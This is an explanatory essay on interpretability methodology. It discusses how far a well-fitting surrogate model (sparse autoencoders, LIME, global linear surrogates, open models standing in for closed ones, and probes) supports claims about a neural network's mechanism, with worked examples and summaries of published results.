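# When a Well-Fitting Surrogate Model Supports Claims About a Network's Mechanism

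## What a surrogate is and what its fit measures

A surrogate model is a simpler model that researchers fit to a more complicated one and study in its place. In research on neural networks, the complicated model is a trained network, called the target network, that researchers want to make a claim about. The surrogate might be a weighted sum of the inputs, a small decision tree, or another network whose parts are easier to label.

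Researchers first check that the surrogate reproduces the target network's internal values or outputs. They then work out how the surrogate gets its answers and report that the network gets its answers the same way. The match is often very close, but it doesn't establish that claim, because two calculations can agree on every answer and still use different methods.

### The target network

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of multiplications and additions, with simple nonlinear functions in between. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and training adjusts them a little at a time until the outputs are good. No programmer chooses the method the finished network uses. Anyone who has the weights can print every intermediate value (the activations) for any input, but there are a great many of these values and they have no labels.

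Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. That running vector is the residual stream. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions, and an MLP part (short for multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Both add their result to the stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer like this, leaving out a rescaling step:

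h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

Because each part only adds to the stream, the stream at any depth equals the starting vector plus everything the layers have written so far. After the last layer, the network converts the vector into a probability for each possible next token. The MLP multiplies its input by a matrix, passes each number through a nonlinear function such as ReLU (which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero), and multiplies the result by another matrix. Without the nonlinear function, the two matrices could be replaced by a single matrix, and the layer would be much easier to understand.

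In this layout, a surrogate can stand in for the whole network (from text to answer), a single MLP layer, or just the vector at one depth. In the last case, the surrogate takes the vector apart and rebuilds it.

### Fitting the surrogate

The practice is about three decades old. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), traces it to early programs such as Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN of 1995, which extracted decision trees from neural networks, and has a general recipe that covers most later versions. Writing f for the target network and g for the surrogate, the recipe is to pick the g that minimises

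L(g, f) + λ·R(g)

where L measures the mismatch between the two models, R measures how complicated the surrogate is, and λ sets the exchange rate between them. The researcher also restricts g to some class of models that people can read. Without the restriction and the penalty, the best surrogate would be a copy of the network, which would fit perfectly and explain nothing. A sparse autoencoder, for example, rebuilds an activation from a few entries of a learned dictionary. In its standard form L is the squared distance between the activation and the rebuilt version, and R is the sum of the strengths of the entries it uses.

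Fit is how closely the surrogate reproduces its training target on a stated set of inputs. A fit score applies only to the inputs used to compute it. A surrogate trained on encyclopedia articles, for example, may match the network closely on other encyclopedia articles (in-distribution) but poorly on computer code (off-distribution).

### Closeness to activations and closeness to outputs

Researchers measure fit in two broad ways. One is to compare activations. If x is the true activation, x̂ the surrogate's version and x̄ the average activation, then the explained variance is

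R² = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

The top of the fraction is the squared error, and the bottom is the error of a lazy surrogate that always answers with the mean. A perfect surrogate scores 1 and the lazy one scores 0. (The same formula works on a network's final predictions when those are plain numbers, and surrogates for such networks often carry an R² of that kind.)

The other way is to compare outputs. A language model outputs a probability distribution over next tokens, and the standard comparison is the KL divergence, the sum over tokens t of p(t)·log(p(t)/q(t)), where p is the original distribution and q is the new one. It is 0 when the two are identical. If the network gives two candidate tokens 90% and 10%, and the altered version gives them 80% and 20%, the divergence is about 0.04.

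A surrogate for one layer has no next-token distribution of its own, so researchers borrow the network's. In a splice-in test they run the network up to some point, put the surrogate's output in place of the original activation, let the remaining layers run as usual, and see how the predictions change. They report the KL divergence or the rise in loss, which is the model's average penalty for giving low probability to the token that really came next. Barez and colleagues also describe a rescaled version, loss recovery:

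(loss with surrogate − loss with activation removed) / (original loss − loss with activation removed)

A value near 1 is good, but it depends on how the activation is removed. Suppose the original loss is 3.0 and substituting the surrogate raises it to 3.5. If setting the activation to zero gives a loss of 12, the surrogate recovers 94%. If the activation is instead replaced with its average, giving a loss of 5, the same surrogate recovers 75%.

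Some surrogates are trained to match both the outputs and the hidden activations of the original network. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) combines KL divergence on the outputs with a normalised squared error on the hidden activations, and adds a penalty for the divergence that results when activations from one model pass through the remaining layers of the other.

### Why the two can part

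Take a network whose output depends on two internal values, h1 and h2, by the rule

output = 5·h1 + 0·h2

One surrogate gets h1 wrong by 0.1 and h2 exactly right, an error of (0.1, 0). Another has an error of (0, 0.1). Both have a squared error of 0.01, so any score based on activations ranks them equally. But the first error changes the output by 0.5, while the second doesn't change it.

The general rule behind this is a first-order approximation. Let M be whatever the researcher reads off at the end, such as the loss, and let δ be the surrogate's error at the splice point. Then

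change in M ≈ gradient of M · δ

The gradient lists how strongly M responds to a small change in each internal value; in the example it is (5, 0). When the quantity of interest is a whole layer's output instead of a single number, each output has its own gradient, and these gradients are stacked into a matrix called the Jacobian. For a nonlinear layer, the Jacobian changes with the input.

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) expand the dot product in the rule, writing the change in the prediction as the length of the error times the length of the readout direction times the cosine of the angle between them. Squared error determines only the length of the error. A small error along the readout direction can therefore shift the prediction considerably, while a large error at right angles to it has no effect.

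The first-order rule is exact in the toy example because the output is linear. In real networks it leaves out a term that grows with the square of the error, ½·δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives (how fast the gradient itself changes), plus smaller higher-order terms. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied attribution patching, a popular shortcut that uses the rule to estimate how changing one component affects the output. They traced most of its error to curvature in the layers downstream of that component. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the changed component, and the two hardly correlated (r = 0.04). So one can't tell from the spliced layer alone how bad the approximation will be.

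KL divergence is at its minimum when the surrogate's error is zero, so its gradient there is zero and it grows roughly with the square of a small error. The growth also depends heavily on the error's direction. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated activations toward many directions while keeping their length constant, and found that the most responsive directions changed KL divergence up to about 70 times as much as the least responsive ones. They also saw activation plateaus, where small disturbances barely change the network's output and only larger ones have much effect. A surrogate with small errors may therefore get a better splice-in score than the accuracy of its activations warrants.

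Explained variance can mislead badly. Some language models produce massive activations, a few enormous values at certain token positions, which push nearly all the variance into a single direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that sparse autoencoders trained on a middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Only about 1.1 of every 1,000 units of variance in that layer lie outside that direction, so missing a third of that amount leaves only 0.04% of the total unexplained. This hidden error still harmed the models in splice-in tests. With the same limit on active dictionary entries, the autoencoders did up to 44% less damage to the affected models when Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards.

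Squared error and measures of downstream performance often do move together. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao and colleagues (2024) held the number of active entries fixed, varied only the size of the dictionary, and found that squared error followed a clean power law with both KL divergence and the rise in loss. The pattern broke when they changed the number of active entries after training. Their type of autoencoder also beat earlier types by more on downstream loss than on squared error. It seems fair to use squared error as a rough guide when comparing surrogates of one design, and to distrust it when comparing different designs. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on the KL divergence itself, arguing that training on squared error can use up a limited dictionary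 on features that matter little to the network's performance.

A good splice-in score shows that the later layers can use the surrogate's output, but not whether the surrogate computes it the way the network does.

### Four claims a surrogate might support

Suppose a surrogate closely fits a network that scores loan applications. A modest claim is that the surrogate predicts the network's outputs, so if the surrogate rejects an application, the network probably will too. Good fit on new applications of the same kind is direct evidence for this claim. But a surrogate can fit well and still miss what makes the network useful. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted linear surrogates to networks that predict numerical quantities. Several surrogates matched the network closely yet predicted the real data worse than a linear model trained directly on that data.

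A stronger claim is that the surrogate identifies the inputs that matter, for example that income drove the refusal and postcode didn't. Testing this requires changing those inputs and observing how the network responds. Chlenski and colleagues did this with eleven language models on yes-or-no reading questions, treating each model as a possible surrogate for each of the others. They deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how far each model's preference for "yes" over "no" shifted. For the typical pair, the squared correlation was 0.718 for answers and 0.451 for shifts. These surrogates are full language models, so the figures don't carry over directly to a simple surrogate such as a decision tree. Part of the gap also comes from pooling questions with different true answers, which lets easy agreement about the correct answer raise the first figure. The gap narrows among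 questions with the same true answer, and it reverses where both models answer correctly. Agreement on answers and agreement on reasons are still separate quantities that have to be measured separately.

A claim about what a layer represents, for instance that layer 12 encodes the applicant's ratio of debt to income, is stronger still. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt three conditions for such a claim from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The activations must carry information about the ratio, the network must use that information, and it must be possible to make the network treat one ratio as another by inserting the wrong activation. A surrogate that predicts the ratio from layer 12 with high accuracy shows that the first condition is met, but testing the other two requires experiments on the network.

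The strongest claim is mechanistic. It is a claim about which intermediate steps the network carries out and how they cause its output. In the loan case, it might be that layer 12 divides debt by income and layer 15 compares the result with a threshold. A surrogate is mechanistically faithful if it reaches its output by the same steps as the target network. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the worry that a surrogate uses different steps to sorting algorithms, which put a list in the same order by different procedures. People also use "faithful" for the weaker property of giving the same outputs, which causes confusion.

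### Two ways to add up to 100

A small example shows how far apart the weakest and strongest claims are. Suppose the target is a program that sums the whole numbers from 1 to n with a loop, adding each number in turn to a running total that starts at 0. Someone fits a surrogate to it and gets the formula n(n+1)/2. Both give 5,050 for n = 100, and they agree for all other values of n. The surrogate therefore fits perfectly, on and off distribution, and no further input-output data could distinguish it from the program.

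An intervention will distinguish the loop from the formula. To intervene on a calculation is to change an internal value and observe what changes downstream. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes this as overriding the rule that normally sets a variable, fixing its value, and letting the rest of the calculation run. After step 50, the loop's running total is 1,275. If we add 10 to that total and let the loop finish, the output is 5,060. The formula has no running total to change. It multiplies 100 by 101 to get 10,100 and then halves the result, so adding 10 before the halving makes the output 5,055. It would therefore be wrong to claim that the target program works by multiplying and halving, even though the formula matched its outputs perfectly before the intervention.

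One intervention doesn't always distinguish two mechanisms, though. Adding 10 to the running total halfway through gives 5,060 whether a loop counts up from 1 to 100 or down from 100 to 1. But after 50 steps the upward loop's total is 1,275 and the downward loop's is 3,775. If both totals are set to 1,275 at that point, the upward loop still ends at 5,050, while the downward one ends at 2,550. Which rival mechanisms an experiment can rule out depends on the choice of intervention, much as what a fit score covers depends on the choice of inputs.

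Neural networks are harder than loops, because nobody has the source code in readable form and the candidate steps are themselves guesses. The inference that researchers draw from a well-fitting surrogate has the same shape all the same:

1. The surrogate fits the network.
2. The surrogate works by steps M.
3. So the network works by steps M.

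## LIME and other surrogates that see only inputs and outputs

A surrogate built only from a network's outputs can't distinguish between mechanisms that give the same answers, such as a loop and a formula that return the same sums. Such surrogates are still popular because they work on any model that returns a prediction, including one whose weights are secret. The best known is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). In *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), Knab, Marton and colleagues counted more than 21,000 papers that had cited that paper by January 2025.

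### How LIME builds an explanation

LIME explains one prediction at a time. Suppose a classifier f reads a film review and outputs the probability that the review is positive. To explain the output for one review x, a researcher using LIME would:

1. Describe the review as a row of switches, one for each word, all of them on.
2. Make many altered copies by turning random sets of switches off, which deletes those words.
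3. Run the classifier on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded outputs from the switches, using at most K words.
6. Read the coefficients. A positive one marks a word that pushes the output up.

For images, the switches control patches of similar pixels, and turning one off greys out the patch. LIME's settings vary with the application. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026), which applies LIME to a classifier that flags unsafe prompts, uses 1,500 altered copies of each prompt and a limit of 25 words.

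In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the altered copies, where z is the altered text and z′ is its row of switches (1 for on, 0 for off). Ω(g) is infinite if g uses more than K words and zero otherwise. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. This is the previous section's general recipe for surrogates, except that a mismatch near x counts more than one far away. Searching every set of K words would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues choose the words with the lasso, a regression whose penalty drives most coefficients to zero, and then refit the coefficients by least squares.

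Suppose the classifier gives the two-word review "not good" a score of 0.1, "not" alone 0.4, "good" alone 0.9 and an empty text 0.5. If all four texts count equally, the best linear model has a coefficient of −0.45 for "not" and +0.05 for "good". If σ is so small that the empty text hardly counts, the coefficients become −0.8 and −0.3. The classifier hasn't changed, but the coefficient for "good" has gone from slightly favourable to clearly unfavourable. The second pair is right about this review, since deleting "good" raises the score from 0.1 to 0.4. The first pair also includes the effect of adding "good" to an empty text, which raises the score from 0.5 to 0.9.

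### What local fidelity measures

Ribeiro and colleagues require the surrogate to match the network's behaviour near the input being explained. They call this local fidelity, and the weighted squared error in the formula measures it. The meaning of a good score depends on how "near" is defined, as an example with a single number as input shows.

Take f(x) = x² and explain it at x = 1. Draw points from a normal distribution centred at 1 with standard deviation s, and write each point as x = 1 + u. Then

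f(x) = 1 + 2u + u²

The slope of the best-fitting line is the covariance of f with u, divided by the variance of u. The u² term adds nothing to that covariance because the normal distribution is symmetric, so the slope is 2 at any width. The line captures the 2u term, which has variance 4s², and misses the variation in the u² term, which has variance 2s⁴. Therefore

R² = 4s² / (4s² + 2s⁴) = 4 / (4 + 2s²)

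At s = 0.1 this is 0.995, and at s = 1 it is 0.667. The function, the point and the fitted slope are the same in both cases, and only the neighbourhood differs. A high score is also cheap when s is small, because almost any smooth curve looks straight from close enough. (The constant slope is a peculiarity of x². For x³ the fitted slope at 1 is 3 + 3s², which is 3.03 at the smaller width and 6 at the larger.)

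This calculation doesn't depend on how the network computes x². One network might multiply x by itself, and another might multiply x by x − 1 and then add x. Both get a slope of 2 and the same R². More samples wouldn't distinguish them, and neither would a better surrogate, because a parabola would fit both perfectly.

The choice of width greatly affects how closely LIME's surrogate matches the network. For a table with n columns, LIME's default width is ¾√n, which Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, consider too wide to count as local. They measured the root mean squared error between LIME's surrogate and a small neural network trained on a wine dataset with 13 columns. The error in predicted probability was 0.064 at width 0.1 and 0.499 at the default width of about 2.7. Part of the improvement at narrow widths is automatic, because the network's output has less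 room to vary there. But the surrogate at the default width hardly explains the network's output, since a surrogate that always predicted 0.5 would have an error of at most 0.5.

### A good average can hide an error where it matters

In the x² example with s = 1, the least-squares line is 2 + 2u. It predicts 2 at x = 1, the point it is supposed to explain, where the true value is 1. The line 1 + 2u gets that point right but fits the neighbourhood worse, with a mean squared error of 3 rather than 2.

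Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) distinguish fidelity error from relevance error. Fidelity error is the average mismatch between surrogate and network over the whole neighbourhood of the input being explained. Relevance error measures how far the network's output changes from its output on that input, counting only inputs that are equivalent to it under the explanation. In their example, a bank approves a loan and the explanation is that the applicant earns at least $65,000 and has debts below 30% of income. A reader will apply this to other people who meet both conditions. If the network refuses 2% of them, the relevance error is 0.02.

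A low fidelity error can coexist with a higher relevance error, because the people who match the explanation may be a small part of the neighbourhood. Koriche and colleagues prove a limit on the difference. They consider explanations that use at most k features and reproduce the network's output exactly at the original input, a condition they call anchoring. For these,

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k · fidelity error

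Here σ measures how tightly the sampled inputs cluster around the original, so a larger σ means a narrower neighbourhood, whereas in LIME it means a wider one. The bound assumes the worst case, in which all the error falls on inputs that match the explanation. With five features and σ = 1, those inputs make up at least about 21% of the neighbourhood, so their error can be up to about 4.8 times the average. For example, it could be nearly 0.10 when the average is 0.02. At σ = 3 the factor falls to 1.3.

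Koriche and colleagues conclude from this that fidelity is a reliable proxy when explanations are short and anchored. That seems fair for tight neighbourhoods, though a factor of 4.8 is not small for loan decisions. The relation also holds in only one direction, since an explanation can be accurate for everyone it covers and still have a poor average score because it fails elsewhere.

LIME doesn't enforce anchoring, so the guarantee doesn't extend to it. In all 160 explanation tasks, across 16 datasets, LIME's surrogate did not match the network's output at the explained input. It still sometimes had lower fidelity error than the anchored methods. On the Nomao dataset, for instance, it averaged 0.190, against 0.224 for the exact version of the anchored method. The anchored methods had lower relevance error throughout, so the pattern in the x² example also appears in real data.

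### Copies that don't look like real inputs

The neighbourhood depends on what the altered copies contain as well as their distance from the original input. *LIME-LLM* (2026) gives the example of "The movie was bad", which becomes "movie bad" when LIME deletes two words. The classifier learned from ordinary sentences, and its training didn't determine how it should handle fragments. LIME still fits its surrogate to the classifier's outputs on these fragments and scores the surrogate on them too, so a good score may reflect behaviour that never occurs in use.

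For each of 717 newsgroup posts, *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework* (Akhavan Rahnama and Boström, 2019) compared LIME's altered copies with the most similar real posts, using a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. With 20 copies and 20 real posts, the test found a difference for all 717. The classifier's outputs on the two groups also differed in 72% of cases, and in nearly all cases once the samples reached 100. The result was the same for an image network.

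This is weaker evidence against LIME than it first appears, because twenty cut-down versions of one post will inevitably differ from twenty separate posts, and a statistical test can detect a difference that does no harm. The results do establish that fit on the copies and fit on real neighbours are different quantities, so anyone who wants the second has to measure it. *LIME-LLM* tries to reduce the difference by having a language model write fluent variants to replace the fragments. The neighbourhood then depends on what that model tends to write, so the researcher should also report which model was used.

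Because the copies are random, LIME's explanations are also unstable, and two runs on the same prediction can return different coefficients. Knab and colleagues list this instability among LIME's main problems. Someone can also exploit the differences between the copies and real inputs to make the explanations deliberately misleading. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers whose LIME explanations hide the feature they use.

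### When attributions do no better than guessing

Feature attribution methods, including LIME, give each input feature a score for its part in a prediction. Two popular alternatives to LIME are SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the features by a rule from game theory, and integrated gradients, which adds up the network's gradient along a straight path from a reference input to the real one. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that two of the axioms these methods satisfy, and that their defenders cite in their favor, contribute to the problem.

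The first axiom, completeness, requires the scores to add up to the difference between the network's output on x and its average output on a set of baseline inputs. The second, linearity, requires that if the network is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's score equals the score it would get from its own function alone.

A single feature is enough to show the problem. Suppose f(1) = 3, and the baseline is the input 0, where f(0) = 1. Completeness requires the score at x = 1 to be 2, whether the function is rising, falling or flat there. So a loan applicant can't use the score to decide whether to raise or lower the feature.

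The theorem extends this to many features under two conditions:

- The feature can vary over an interval around x, and some of the baseline lies outside the part of that interval the question is about.
- The class of possible networks is rich enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with simple bends elsewhere. Networks with ReLU units meet this condition at moderate size.

Bilodeau and colleagues then consider any rule that uses only a complete and linear attribution to decide between two hypotheses about the network near x, such as "raising this feature raises the output" and "raising it lowers the output". The rule has a worst-case chance of being right under each hypothesis, and the two chances add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves. The proof constructs two networks that behave in opposite ways near x, then changes each network's outputs farther from x until their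 attributions are equal.

A worst-case result over all possible networks may not hold for the networks that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used each method to infer which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. The theorem doesn't cover LIME, which doesn't satisfy the axioms, but the experiments included it. LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular data, failed on other tasks, and was no better than guessing on images. Bilodeau and colleagues found no way to predict which of these would happen.

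*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a proof, checked by the proof assistant Lean, that when features rise and fall together, such as income and credit limit, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, stable across equally good models, and complete (ordering every feature) all at once. It proposes averaging over many models and not ranking features within a correlated group. The result should concern anyone who reads the ranking as a fact about lending, but not someone asking about one fixed network, who doesn't need stability across models.

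### One linear surrogate for a whole network

A global surrogate is one simple model fitted to the network's outputs across an entire dataset, so there is no neighbourhood to choose. For linear surrogates, Eshbaugh proposes a linearity score, which is the R² between the network's outputs and those of the linear model that best approximates the network. On a synthetic curve, y = x·sin(x) plus noise, the network predicted the data with an R² of 0.98, and its linearity score was −0.01. The low score is correct because no straight line comes close to the network's outputs.

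On a medical insurance dataset the score was 0.92, high enough that many people would accept the linear surrogate as an account of the network. The network explained 87% of the variance in real insurance costs, the surrogate explained 67%, and a linear model fitted directly to the costs explained 78%. Some of the gap between the two linear models is expected. Both use the same inputs, and least squares finds the best linear fit to the costs, so a linear model fitted to something else can at best match it on the same data. The gap between the surrogate and the network is more informative, because the network's advantage over a linear model comes from its nonlinear part, which a linear surrogate leaves out. Here that part accounted for only 8% of the variation in the network's outputs.

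The linearity score also depends on the range of inputs. Eshbaugh trained networks on California housing data from the middle 80% of incomes and then tested the surrogates on the extremes. The score was about 0.65 in both the middle and the top tenth, but 0.289 in the bottom tenth. The surrogate predicted house prices clearly worse than the network in the middle but better in the top tenth, even though the score was about the same in both. The score measures only the surrogate's agreement with the network, which limits what anyone can infer from it about prices.

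### An open model standing in for a closed one

Many of the most widely used language models are available only through a company's servers. Outsiders can send and receive text, sometimes with probabilities for the most likely next tokens, but they can't inspect the weights. Researchers who study an open model instead, and assume the closed one works the same way, are using the open model as a surrogate. Nobody fitted it to the closed model, so its fit is however closely the two already agree.

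The sentence-deletion study by Chlenski and colleagues, described in the previous section, measures that agreement using only the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens "yes" and "no". A model's preference for "yes" is its log-odds, log P(yes) − log P(no). They call agreement on the log-odds "prediction fidelity" and agreement on how the log-odds change after a deletion "attribution fidelity". The eleven models came from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, and the open ones ranged from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. The study left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because they provide no token probabilities.

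Which of the two is higher depends on the questions one counts, as the median squared correlations show:

| Questions included | Agreement on answers | Agreement on effects of deletion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| True answer is yes | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| True answer is no | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| True answer is yes, both models correct | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| True answer is no, both models correct | 0.197 | 0.508 |

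When both models are correct, they can differ only in how confident they are, and their confidence levels agree rather little. So the first row doesn't establish that models generally share answers but not reasons. Agreement on effects also depends on the size of the deleted piece. It fell to 0.168 when Chlenski and colleagues deleted single words instead of sentences.

The open models' internal values could also be compared. A transformer's attention weights set how much each position draws on every other position, and people often take them to show what the model is using. Average attention weights were very similar across models, with a median squared correlation of 0.904. But one model's attention weights explained almost none of the variation in another model's response to deletions, with a median of 0.002. Agreement between two models was 0.843 on how far deleting a sentence moved their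 final internal vectors, but only 0.201 on how far that movement pointed towards "yes" or "no". Two models can therefore be very similar on an internal measure that may have almost nothing to do with what changes their answers.

An open surrogate is still useful in some cases. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to guess which sentence of a passage mattered most to GPT-4o. On the third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's own answer, the guess was right 82% of the time, compared with 29% for chance and 63% for picking the sentence that shares the most words with the question. On the remaining prompts, it was right 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the prompts where its guesses were reliable. The exact percentages may not hold for newer models, but anyone with access to token probabilities can repeat the measurement.

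### Claims that these surrogates support

Besides predicting a network's answers, these surrogates can support claims about which inputs matter. The best evidence comes from models whose important inputs are already known. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words per review, so they could check LIME's explanations against the words the models used. LIME recovered over 90% of those words. These models were easy to explain because they used few features and, in the case of logistic regression, were nearly linear.

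"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, deliberately trained a bad image classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten of its predictions, 12 suspected that it was relying on snow. After they saw LIME's explanations, 25 did, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. Most students had correctly identified what the classifier depended on, but they weren't asked how it detected snow.

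In practice nobody knows the right answer beforehand, so such an explanation works best as a hypothesis to test. To test it without a surrogate, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then querying the network many times near the input. If there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, the test's accuracy is guaranteed. In their example, about 20,000 queries are enough to find out whether any of ten features affects the output by more than 1% when it changes by 5%. The test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect over 90% of the time. The number of queries needed grows exponentially when features have to change together.

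Input-output evidence can also rule out mechanisms. If replacing the snow with grass changes the prediction from "wolf" to "husky", every proposed mechanism that ignores the background is wrong. The classifier also predicted "wolf" when the bottom of the picture was light but had no snow, which rules out a mechanism that detects only snow texture.

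## Probes that read a property from a layer

A probe is a classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. They freeze the network, run it on labelled examples, store the activations of one layer, and train the probe to predict the labels from them. A linear probe multiplies the activation by a matrix and converts the result into probabilities. An MLP probe first passes the activation through one or two hidden layers of ReLU units. Researchers have used probes to predict parts of speech, the position of discs on a game board, and whether a model is lying.

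LIME's linear model imitates the network's outputs, but a probe's training target comes from the researcher. Its accuracy therefore measures how well a layer predicts the researcher's labels. Suppose a probe reads the tense of a sentence's main verb from layer 6 with 95% accuracy. People might take this as evidence for any of three claims:

- Layer 6 contains information about tense.
- The network encodes tense in the form that the probe reads, for example as a direction in activation space.
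- The network uses this information to produce its output.

The first claim holds almost automatically. A sentence determines its own tense, so any layer that preserves the whole sentence also preserves its tense, and a flexible enough probe with enough training data can recover it. The other two claims require evidence beyond the probe's accuracy.

### Random labels and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to estimate how much of a probe's accuracy comes from what the probe itself learns. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. The network can't have learned these tags, so a probe can only predict them by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

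A small example shows how a flexible probe does well on random labels. Suppose a layer represents each of eight words by a single number from 1 to 8, with nouns at 1 to 4 and verbs at 5 to 8. A linear probe can place only one threshold on this line, and it gets every word right by placing it at 4.5. With random labels, such as N, V, V, N, V, N, N, V, the best single threshold gets five of the eight right, or 62.5%, so the linear probe's selectivity is 37.5 points.

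An MLP probe can bend its output once for each hidden unit. The random labels switch five times along the line, so five ReLU units are enough to fit them. This probe scores 100% on both tasks, so its selectivity is zero. It would also score 100% on the real task if the layer stored the words in alphabetical order, with nouns and verbs mixed. Its accuracy is therefore not evidence that the layer separates nouns from verbs.

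Hewitt and Liang found the same pattern in ELMo, an early language model. An MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% on real tags and 92.8% on random ones, for a selectivity of 4.5. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, for a selectivity of 26.0. Cutting the MLP probe to ten hidden units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain such probes, didn't reliably raise selectivity.

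The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, so the probe there may rely on it more.

This explanation also shows a weakness of the measure, which is that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. The same linear probe scored 71.2% on random tags from the first layer and 65.2% from the second. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after a probe that looked the most selective by other tests was the least selective by this measure.

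Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. Earlier states work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main experiments beat this control, by an average AUC margin of 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

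### Properties the network never needed

A selective probe can still find information that the network doesn't need for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to classify whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. They then trained probes to distinguish past from present tense on other sentences.

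For one of the networks, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% when the same network was trained on an equal amount of data with mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. With random starting vectors, accuracy fell to about 63%, but was still nearly the same whether or not tense varied in training.

Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which a network had to determine whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half the strings, which did not affect the answer. A probe could still detect whether the "c" was present well above chance, though less well in networks with fewer hidden units. A network with spare capacity may retain information about its input that the task doesn't require.

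### Removing a property and measuring the damage

If a network uses a property, removing it should hurt the network's performance. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on BERT, a language model that predicts words from the context on both sides. Their procedure was:

1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Remove the direction it reads from every activation. For a direction w of length 1, this replaces the activation z with z − (w·z)w.
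3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no linear probe does more than a point better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the result to BERT's word-prediction layer and measure its accuracy.

As a control they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal BERT predicted 94% of words correctly. The table gives percentages:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Words correct, property removed | Words correct, random directions removed |
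|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named-entity type | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The probes predicted phrase boundaries far better than chance, but removing the boundary information did not hurt BERT's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage from removal. The result for grammatical relations is weak evidence because the procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random did nearly as much damage.

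In this experiment, BERT's input included the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start and end lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, respectively. Random removal lowered it by less than half a point. So BERT may use phrase boundaries slightly when it predicts a hidden word from context.

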